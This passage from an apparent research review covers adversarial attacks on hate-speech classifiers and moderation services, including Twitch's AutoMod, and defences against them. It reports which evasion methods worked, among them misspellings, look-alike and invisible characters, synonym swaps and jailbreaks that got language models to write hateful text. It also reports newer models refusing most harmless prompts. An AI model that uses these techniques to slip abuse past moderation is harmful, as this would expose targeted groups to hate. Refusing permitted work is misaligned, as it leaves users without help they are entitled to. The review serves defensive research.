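Becker and colleagues also tested the attacks on a fresh random sample of 120 texts, and most succeeded less often. DeepWordBug's success rate fell to 66.7% against omni-Moderation and 71.7% against Perspective. Becker and colleagues think *HateBench* overestimated the success rates because it chose its texts with a lower threshold for text-Moderation than it used in the attacks. As a result, six of the 120 texts passed text-Moderation before anyone changed them.

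This explanation is doubtful. The original calculation appears to have already left those six out, since its total was 114. Success also fell against Perspective and TweetHate, whose thresholds were the same in both steps. One sample of 120 texts may have been easier to alter than the other, in which case success rates from so few texts are not accurate to within a few points.

### What newer language models refuse to write

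Some language models now refuse to write the hateful text that a hate campaign needs. Becker and colleagues sent the *HateBench* prompts to the six original models and three newer ones, 1,836 times each, and used GPT-5-mini to label the answers.

| Model | Hateful answers in *HateBench* | Hateful answers in the repeat | Refusals in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
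| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 | 1,520 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Mistral-Instruct | – | 1,253 | 6 |

Both jailbreaks had stopped working on GPT-4, and one had stopped working on GPT-3.5. The earlier study used the same two jailbreaks, so the zeros don't show that a new one would fail. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS also refused many, and probably most, of the harmless requests. Half of the prompts, 918 per model, asked for something positive or neutral, but each model gave only about 315 answers that weren't refusals.

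Refusals by OpenAI's models do little to limit the supply of generated hate speech, because abusers can use other models. Mistral-Instruct is a small model that anyone can download, and more than two thirds of its answers were hateful.

Becker and colleagues say that detectors still do worse on texts from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But because GPT-5-nano's refusals left no hateful texts from that model, the repeat could measure only false alarms on its texts, not missed hate. The evidence about GPT-4 still comes from the original texts.

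### Twitch's AutoMod

The tests described so far sent texts to a scoring service. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) instead tested AutoMod, a moderation tool inside the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod checks the live chat, and each streamer can set how strictly it filters several kinds of content.

From December 2024 to January 2025, the team sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through private Twitch channels. They set all the discrimination filters to the strictest level and recorded which messages AutoMod blocked. Mass testing was difficult even though the team kept to the posting limits, because Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that sent the messages, and the team needed about 30 of them.

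| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts that all annotators found offensive, or not | 19% | 9% |
| Texts that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages, even though no one had altered them for the test. On the texts written to fool classifiers, it blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, which is no better than chance. A stricter setting hardly helped. On the implicit hate from Twitter, moving from the weakest active level to the strictest raised the share of hateful messages blocked from 5.3% to 6.4%.

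Shukla and colleagues then tested whether slurs explained the decisions. They took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110. Since only one expression in each post had changed, this is about as directly as an outsider can show that AutoMod relies on single words.

The same reliance blocks harmless messages. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when they are used in an empowering sense. The team picked 20 sensitive expressions and had GPT-4o write positive or educational sentences with them. One said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because these sentences were designed to contain sensitive expressions, the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often harmless messages are blocked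 in general, although much of that research data is about sensitive subjects too.

To attack AutoMod, the team made six kinds of small spelling changes to 50 sensitive expressions that it always blocked in their normal spelling. AutoMod blocked none of the expressions when they were written backwards, though many readers would miss those as well. The other five kinds of change left the words fairly easy to read, and AutoMod blocked between 4% and 42% of them, depending on the change. It did much better on a few notorious slurs, which it recognised in every form except backwards.

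These changes followed fixed rules, without a search for the most effective version, so the results are more comparable to those from Gröndahl's simple edits than to those from an attack program. Shukla and colleagues did not ask people to rate the altered sentences, but a person can usually read a word with one extra character.

AutoMod may have improved since. The team told Twitch about the results before publishing them.

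### Which services are still running?

Some of these figures describe services that are about to disappear or have already been replaced.

| System | What the figures describe | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | The live service, in both studies | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| text-Moderation | The live service, in *HateBench* | Deprecated by OpenAI |
| omni-Moderation | The version of 26 September 2024 | OpenAI's newer model, in use for the 2026 study |
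| AutoMod | The live tool, December 2024 to January 2025 | Twitch may have changed it |
| TweetHate | A model that anyone can download | Existing copies keep working |

Jigsaw says Perspective will stay active until its closing date, but the company planned to handle requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it won't help users move to another service. Becker and colleagues report that OpenAI has deprecated text-Moderation. Their figures for omni-Moderation are the most recent here, but they describe a version that was already two years old.

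In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure of Perspective API as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research on language, online behaviour and language models. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun an attack on Perspective to check its reported success rate. Researchers will still be able to rerun attacks on a downloadable model such as TweetHate, which is a good reason to include one in any attack study.

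Some Perspective users are replacing it with language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one contributor says that customers already use a feature in which a language model sorts posts according to each community's needs. Another user found an older Gemini model inadequate for their community. A few forum posts can't show how common the change is, but Meta's plans for "AI-first enforcement" suggest a similar shift.

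### Language models as moderators

A language model can follow a written policy without special training, so it is easier to adapt than a classifier such as BERT. It is less clear whether it makes better decisions.

GPT-5-mini's labels in the 2026 study can also be used to judge it as a moderator. Becker and colleagues gave it the UN definition of hate speech with some examples, then compared its labels for the *HateBench* texts with the human ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, the same as TweetHate. It caught 91.8% of the hateful texts, compared with TweetHate's 80.8%, but 18% of the texts it flagged weren't hateful, compared with 11% for TweetHate. GPT-5-mini's F1 score ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians.

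GPT-5-mini wrongly classified 748 of the 4,197 non-hateful texts as hateful, or about 18%. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. With the same error rates on 100,000 tweets, GPT-5-mini would catch about 266 of the 290 hateful ones and wrongly flag nearly 18,000 others. The real number of false flags would probably be much lower, because ordinary tweets are rarely as provocative as these texts, but Tonneau's team saw the same problem with GPT-5.1 on actual tweets.

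Shukla and colleagues report that AutoMod did poorly compared with seven language models of between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, which they gave Twitch's guidelines. But half of their test set was hateful, which understates the problem of false alarms, and moderating a live chat also requires almost immediate decisions.

The research that Becker and colleagues cite is also mixed. Prompted language models often do worse than smaller fine-tuned models on real-world datasets, and many systems that recognise open hate miss hostility presented as a reasoned argument.

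Neither study attacked a language model acting as a moderator. A language model has seen many more misspellings than a BERT model fine-tuned on 20,000 tweets, and it can use the rest of the sentence to work out a disguised word. It might therefore resist changed letters better, but this is conjecture. NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard both use language models, yet of the four tools that *TaeBench* tested on altered Davidson tweets, NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest and Llama Guard the most, so using a language model doesn't guarantee robustness.

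### What carries over from the tweets of 2017?

Classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets relied on names and topics, and the services for which there is evidence rely on particular words in the same way. A single slur changed AutoMod's decisions. In *HateBench*, "gay" was the word with the most influence on Perspective, text-Moderation and TweetHate, and several other names of groups were among the top 15 for each. DynaHate, the source of LFTW's training data, and the private data behind commercial services come from elsewhere, and audits find similar errors in the services, so this can't be only a quirk of the Davidson and Founta datasets.

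The success rates on tweets don't hold for machine-written texts. TextBugger succeeded in about 55% of attempts on the Davidson tweets and in 77% to 85% on the machine-written texts. DeepWordBug was the second-best program on the tweets but had the lowest success rate against each of the four detectors on the machine-written texts. Machine-written texts in the full *HateBench* collection averaged 66 words, against 14 for the tweets, which gives a program more words to change. The attacks on them could also use more than the 500 queries that *TCAB* allowed.

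The findings also depend on the score threshold. Both *HateBench* studies treated a text as having evaded Perspective once its score fell below 0.356. The Coral comment system acts only above 0.8 by default, so an attacker there would need smaller changes, and some of the hateful texts might pass unchanged.

Changes in slang affect old classifiers even without an attack. A model trained on tweets from 2017 has no labelled examples of insults coined later, so it may miss them even in their normal spelling. These misses would lower recall but would not show up in attack success rates. None of these studies ran a Davidson-trained classifier on recent tweets to measure the effect.

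Larger models haven't solved the problem. GPT-5-mini was only as accurate as TweetHate, and Llama Guard missed more of the altered tweets than Detoxify, a much smaller classifier. Size may still help against particular attacks, such as misspellings, but testing this fairly would require running the same attack on small and large models with the same policy and threshold.

Differences in policy can change what counts as an evasion. *TCAB* treats a Davidson tweet that is offensive but not hateful as toxic, so getting it past the classifier is a success. Twitch has a separate profanity filter, and if a streamer leaves it off, the same tweet could appear in the chat unaltered without violating the streamer's settings. The two policies are much closer on hateful tweets, but few of the Davidson tweets that *TCAB* attacked are hateful.

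## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Training a classifier on altered texts is the defence with the best evidence for tweets. On the Davidson dataset it cut one attack's success rate from 72% to between 6% and 8%, though it probably also caused more mistakes on unaltered tweets. Cleaning the text first takes fewer resources but stops only some attacks, and programs that detect altered text raise too many false alarms to block posts on their own. Some published results are weaker than they look, because researchers tested the defence on texts made to fool the undefended classifier, while a real attacker can adapt to the defended one.

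### Cleaning the input

A cleaning program changes the text before the classifier scores it. It can:

- correct the spelling, so that "rubbsih" becomes "rubbish" again
- replace look-alike characters with the letters they imitate, such as a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a"
- delete invisible characters, which an attacker can put inside a word to break it up without any visible change

Look-alike and invisible characters are easier to defend against, because a program can look them up in a table and treat them the same way every time. The attack that removed most of ALBERT's accuracy on hate speech used only these two kinds of character, so a complete table should undo most of that damage. Someone has to keep updating the table, though, because new look-alikes appeared in tweets every year until at least 2022.

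Spelling correction involves more guesswork. A checker is likely to miss "moron" with the "r" removed, because "moon" is a correctly spelled word. In Gröndahl's experiments, a checker barely helped the Davidson-trained classifier.

None of this affects an attack that uses correctly spelled words. Chai and colleagues conclude that cleaning works well against changed letters and can also catch rare synonyms, but is much less effective against common synonyms and rephrased sentences. Xie and colleagues describe a method that replaces infrequent words with more frequent ones and compares the text before and after, but an attacker who knows about it can choose common words. Cleaning also does nothing about added harmless words or code words.

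Cleaning can also damage ordinary text. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble Russian, so a sensible program would replace them only in words that mix alphabets. Removing invisible characters would misspell many Persian words and split some emoji into separate symbols. A spelling checker may change names, slang and dialect into something the writer didn't mean. The platform can leave the post itself intact by cleaning only the classifier's copy, but a bad correction can still cause a wrong decision.

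A language model can undo more than spelling changes. When Chai and colleagues used one to reverse the alterations in rumour tweets, the success rate of an attack that rephrases text fell from 44% to 20%. But the platform then has to run a language model on every post, which takes far more computation than looking up characters in a table.

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the text. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ; x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on a text x with the correct label y, and is usually −ln(p), where p is the score for the correct label. An abusive text with an abuse score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. If an attacker lowers the score to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61. Adversarial training minimises the average over the training texts of

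L(θ; x, y) + max L(θ; x′, y)

where x′ ranges over all the permitted alterations of x. The second term is the loss on the worst of them, so the classifier can't make the sum small by doing well on the original alone.

No program can check every possible alteration, so researchers run one or more attack programs on the training texts and add the altered versions to the training data with their original labels. The classifier therefore learns to resist the changes these programs make, but when a change makes the original label false, the classifier learns from an incorrect label.

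In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) tested this defence with their own attack, ToxicTrap, a greedy search that can use synonyms, look-alike characters and simple letter edits. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a toxic text benign, so changing a tweet's label from hateful to offensive doesn't count.

Some toxicity classifiers give a text several labels at once, such as insult, threat and obscenity. To fool them, ToxicTrap has to raise the benign label's score above 0.5 and lower every toxic label's score below 0.5. With the team's standard searches, it still succeeded in over 98% of attempts on Wikipedia comments, using about 50 queries per text. In one example, replacing one insult with another lowered the toxicity score from 93% to below 0.1%. After adversarial training, the classifier gave the altered text a toxicity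 score of 87%.

The Davidson tweets were harder to attack. The next table shows results for a BERT classifier that labels them hateful, offensive or neither. F1 and recall are averages over the three labels, measured on unaltered tweets.

| Training data | ToxicTrap success | F1 | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 72.2% | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| Plus ToxicTrap texts | 11.2% | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.938 |
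| Plus texts from five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.932 |

Bespalov and colleagues ran new attacks on each retrained classifier, a fairer test than reusing the old altered tweets. The few attacks that still succeeded had to change about a third of the words, up from a fifth before retraining.

The last row is the most encouraging, because that classifier had never trained on ToxicTrap texts. With a slightly different way of ranking words, ToxicTrap succeeded 8.3% of the time. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. This seems likely, since they adapted the five attacks from popular general-purpose ones, and ToxicTrap combines familiar synonym swaps and letter edits. We can infer little from this result about a really new kind of alteration, such as a code word.

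The retrained classifier was also tested only against fast greedy searches. Before retraining, a beam search had succeeded on 90% of the tweets, using about 440 queries per tweet instead of 48. That search was not run on the retrained classifier, so the 6% figure is too optimistic about how well it would resist a patient attacker.

Other experiments found smaller gains. In Chai and colleagues' comparison on rumour tweets, standard adversarial training lowered the success rate of the most effective attack only from 75% to 63%. The data and attacks differ, so this doesn't contradict the Davidson result, but it is a good reason not to expect 6% elsewhere.

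Training on several attacks also lowered average recall from 0.710 to 0.641. Since this is an average over three labels, the three recalls together fell by about 21 percentage points. Bespalov and colleagues don't say which label's recall fell. If the whole drop was in "neither", the classifier would wrongly flag about 21 more of every 100 harmless tweets. AUC hardly changed, so the classifier still ranked the tweets about as well, and different thresholds might recover much of the lost recall.

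Bad labels could be part of the cause. One tweet in the paper uses a vulgar adjective to complain about a band's arena tour. The recommended version of ToxicTrap replaced the adjective with "lousy", and the classifier then labelled the tweet benign, surely correctly. Adding the altered tweet to the training data as offensive would train the classifier to flag ordinary complaints. In *TCAB*, people judged that about one in five altered Davidson tweets were no longer toxic, so filtering out such texts before retraining seems well worth the money.

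### Recognising altered text

Asthana and colleagues leave the classifier alone and train a second program to judge whether somebody has altered a text, and with which attack. It uses BERT's representation of the text and three further kinds of evidence:

- from the text itself: length, punctuation, capital letters and characters outside the basic Latin set
- from language models: how probable each word is in its context
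- from the victim classifier: its scores, internal activations and gradients

Misspellings and odd synonyms tend to be improbable words. Altered texts can also produce unusual patterns inside the attacked classifier, which the defender can measure because it owns the model.

The table combines results from *TCAB* with Xie and colleagues' results on an earlier version of the same collection. Guessing would give 50% for detection and 8.3% for naming the attack.

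| Test | Detecting an attack | Naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all datasets and victims | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| Davidson tweets, RoBERTa as victim | 93.3% | 64.0% |
| Victim absent from the training data, average | 87% | 57% |
| Attack absent from the training data, average | 86% | – |

Detection works fairly well on new victim models and attacks, though Xie and colleagues tried only three unseen attacks. Their program still needs training on altered texts from the same field, such as film reviews or tweets.

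The averages may overstate how well the detector works. In the abuse datasets, every altered text was originally toxic, while the unaltered texts appear to be a random sample of the whole test set. More than 90% of the Wikipedia and news comments are harmless, so a program that recognised toxicity perfectly and labelled every toxic comment "altered" could score about 95% on them without detecting any alterations. The same program would score only about 58% on the Davidson tweets, which are mostly toxic, so the detector's 93.3% on those tweets is better evidence that it detects attacks rather than toxicity alone.

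False alarms are the larger problem. The tests contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, but on a platform nearly all posts are unaltered. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are altered, and the detector is right 91.7% of the time on both kinds:

- altered posts it detects: 1,000 × 0.917 = 917
- unaltered posts it flags: 99,000 × 0.083 = 8,217

If 1% of posts were altered, only one alarm in ten would be right. If 0.1% were altered, about one in ninety would be. The true share is unknown, but 1% is probably an overestimate, since Tonneau and colleagues found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. For half the alarms to be right at 1%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of ordinary posts.

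### Silencing part of the model

BERT and similar networks contain attention heads, components that control how much the representation of each word draws on the other words. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa that researchers usually attack have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) set the output of each head to zero in turn and measured whether the model did better on texts that had fooled it. They then left the most harmful heads switched off, which requires no retraining.

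The experiments used two datasets, ToxiGen and a set of human-written comments from Jigsaw. In the natural mix, 7.9% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic. The white-box attack shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that increases the error, then picks the nearest real words.

Switching off one attention head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on successfully attacked Jigsaw comments by 70.4 percentage points, from near zero. For Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen, the gain was 37.3 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that accuracy on unattacked text fell by no more than 0.6 points.

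These numbers say much less about evasion than they seem to, because the attack ran in both directions. It also made the classifiers flag harmless comments, such as a complaint about absurdities in the US immigration system. The overall gain therefore mixes two quantities. If a share r of the attacked texts is toxic, then

overall gain = r × (gain on toxic texts) + (1 − r) × (gain on harmless texts)

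Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured the gain at several values of r, with two heads switched off. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw it was 87.06 points at r = 0.1 and 9.90 points at r = 0.9. Solving the two equations gives a gain of about 97 points on harmless texts and about 0 on toxic ones. The same calculation for all four classifiers, and for their accuracy on unaltered texts, gives these changes in percentage points:

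| Classifier | Attacked toxic texts | Attacked harmless texts | Unaltered toxic texts | Unaltered harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 | +3 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +13 | +34 | −2 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +1 | −3 |

On Jigsaw, the defence did not help the classifier catch abuse that had evaded it. It made the classifier flag fewer comments, so the classifier missed a great deal of unaltered abuse that it used to catch. The drop in accuracy looks tiny only because so few of the comments are toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 92% of the time. On a test set that was half toxic, switching off RoBERTa's most important head lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%.

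Switching off heads worked much better for RoBERTa on ToxiGen. It caught about 40% of the hateful texts that had evaded the classifier, and wrongly flagged about three more of every hundred harmless ones. Training on altered texts worked better still. Its accuracy on attacked texts, both hateful and harmless, was 59%, compared with 30% for switching off heads, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered texts.

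Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how much the defence reduced Llama Guard 2's performance, so the limit of 0.6 points doesn't apply to that model. They also tested the altered models on texts made to attack the original ones, but an attacker with white-box access could run the attack again on the model with the heads switched off.

The gains varied across minority groups. On ToxiGen, they ranged from 9.8 points for texts about Chinese people to 43.2 for texts about Native Americans. With BERT on Jigsaw, the gain was 49.7 points for comments that mention Black people and 57.5 for comments that mention white people. Gains for some other groups were larger, up to 100 points, but each of those groups had fewer than 30 attacked comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the differences as unequal vulnerability. But the gains measure how much the defence helped after an attack had succeeded,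 and on Jigsaw a group's gain depends heavily on how many of its attacked comments were harmless.

### Rephrasing the text and averaging the scores

In December 2025, Chai and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't require knowing which attack was used. A language model writes several rephrasings of each post, the classifier scores the original and the rephrasings, and the post is flagged if the average score exceeds a threshold. For example, if an attacker has lowered an abusive post's score to 0.2 but four rephrasings score 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.65, the average is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the post is still flagged.

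They also derive a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision with N rephrasings:

1 − σ² / ((N + 1) δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 77.5% for nine rephrasings and 92.5% for 29.

The formula assumes that the scores vary independently, which is doubtful when one model writes all the rephrasings of a post. It also assumes that the classifier would usually label the message correctly when it is reworded. If the classifier misclassifies a negated statement however it is phrased, averaging makes that error more consistent.

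Chai and colleagues tested the method on PHEME, a dataset of 6,425 tweets about news events, 37% of them rumours. The table gives attack success rates. TFAdjusted replaces words with synonyms, TREPAT rephrases parts of the text, and ExplainDrive makes changes at several levels.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
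| Random synonym replacement | 47% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, BERT | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Rephrasing and averaging, five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The highest attack success rate fell from 74.95% to 31.91% with one classifier and 19.68% with five. Just having a language model clean the text achieved most of the improvement seen with one classifier, and did slightly better against TREPAT. Random synonym replacement also averages over several versions of the text and can come with a mathematical guarantee, but it helped much less here.

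A fuller version of the system weights the scores by their estimated reliability and adds adversarial training. ExplainDrive, an attack this version had not trained on, succeeded 13% of the time against it and about 15% of the time against the closest rival defences. With five classifiers scoring the original post and ten rephrasings, each post would need 55 scores, and the system would also have to generate the rephrasings. A platform could save money by rephrasing only posts near the threshold, but it would then miss posts like the ToxicTrap example, which scored almost zero.

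These results are for rumours, and the method may work less well on hate speech. If the rephrasings lost the hate or its target, as often happened in *HateBench*, they would get low scores and pull down the average for a hateful post. Chai and colleagues chose LLaMA, a model with openly available parameters, because many advanced models reject harmful text, but a model that accepts such text can still soften it when rephrasing. The study's hate-speech dataset, ETHOS, has only 998 texts, with 100 for testing, which is too few to measure such effects precisely.

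### Does a more robust classifier flag more harmless posts?

Some defences may look good partly because they make the classifier flag more comments, since a classifier that flagged everything would be impossible to evade. In at least one case, retraining did make a classifier flag more harmless comments. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained RoBERTa on altered Jigsaw comments, its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 94.5% to 83.6%. Only 7.9% of the unaltered comments are toxic, so even if the retrained classifier missed all of those, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones. Before retraining, it wrongly flagged at most 6%.

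These defences would probably wrongly flag dialect and reclaimed terms more often than other harmless text. The reclaimed form of a slur may differ from the hostile form by only a letter or two, so a spelling checker could turn one into the other, and a classifier that has learned to treat all nearby spellings as the same insult would be unable to tell them apart. The same could happen with dialect spellings. Retraining on synonym attacks could also lead a classifier to flag mild words, if it gives "lousy" the label of the vulgar word it replaced.

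Adversarial training could also have the opposite effect if it makes a classifier depend less on a few words and more on the rest of the sentence. The classifier might then be better at resisting misspellings and recognising friendly uses of a reclaimed term. Adding altered versions of harmless tweets to the training data, including tweets in African American English, would make this more likely. If the only altered tweets are abusive, the classifier learns to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse.

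None of the results above settles the question. Bespalov's recall figures average over three labels, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga compare the groups a text mentions, not the dialects people write in. The studies of dialect bias measured false flags without attacking the classifiers. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by training a classifier with and without a defence, generating new attacks against each version, and comparing their false flags on HateCheck's reclaimed slurs and on harmless tweets in African American English.

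### What people and account records add

People can judge whether an altered post is still abusive, which none of these programs does reliably. But they can't read every post that might be altered, so programs have to select posts for them. In the earlier example, 917 of the detector's 9,134 alarms were for altered posts. Suppose the platform also cleans the flagged posts and sends reviewers only those that then score as abusive. If this step keeps 80% of the altered posts and 2% of the others, reviewers get about 900 posts, more than 80% of them real attacks. These percentages are made up, and slang may well trigger both programs at once, but two weak signals together can be much more useful than either alone.

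Xie and colleagues also expect that a platform could identify the type of attack more easily from a group of related messages, such as several posts from one account, than from a single post. They add that an unfamiliar attack may indicate a more skilled attacker with more resources. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) also trained classifiers to predict from altered text which words the attacker had changed and how much access the attacker had to the target model. Moderators could use the predictions about changed words to find the disguised parts of a post quickly.

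A platform can look for attackers by counting how many of an account's posts a detector flags. If an account posts only altered texts, the detector would almost certainly flag at least five out of ten. For an innocent account, the chance of that is about 0.07% if the detector wrongly flags 8.3% of ordinary posts and its errors are independent. But the errors aren't independent, because someone whose normal spelling or dialect triggers a false alarm will keep triggering them, and will look more like an attacker with every post. Xie and colleagues also warn that people alter text to escape surveillance, so the same tools could expose dissidents. A platform that counts flagged posts should therefore have a person read the account's posts before suspending it.
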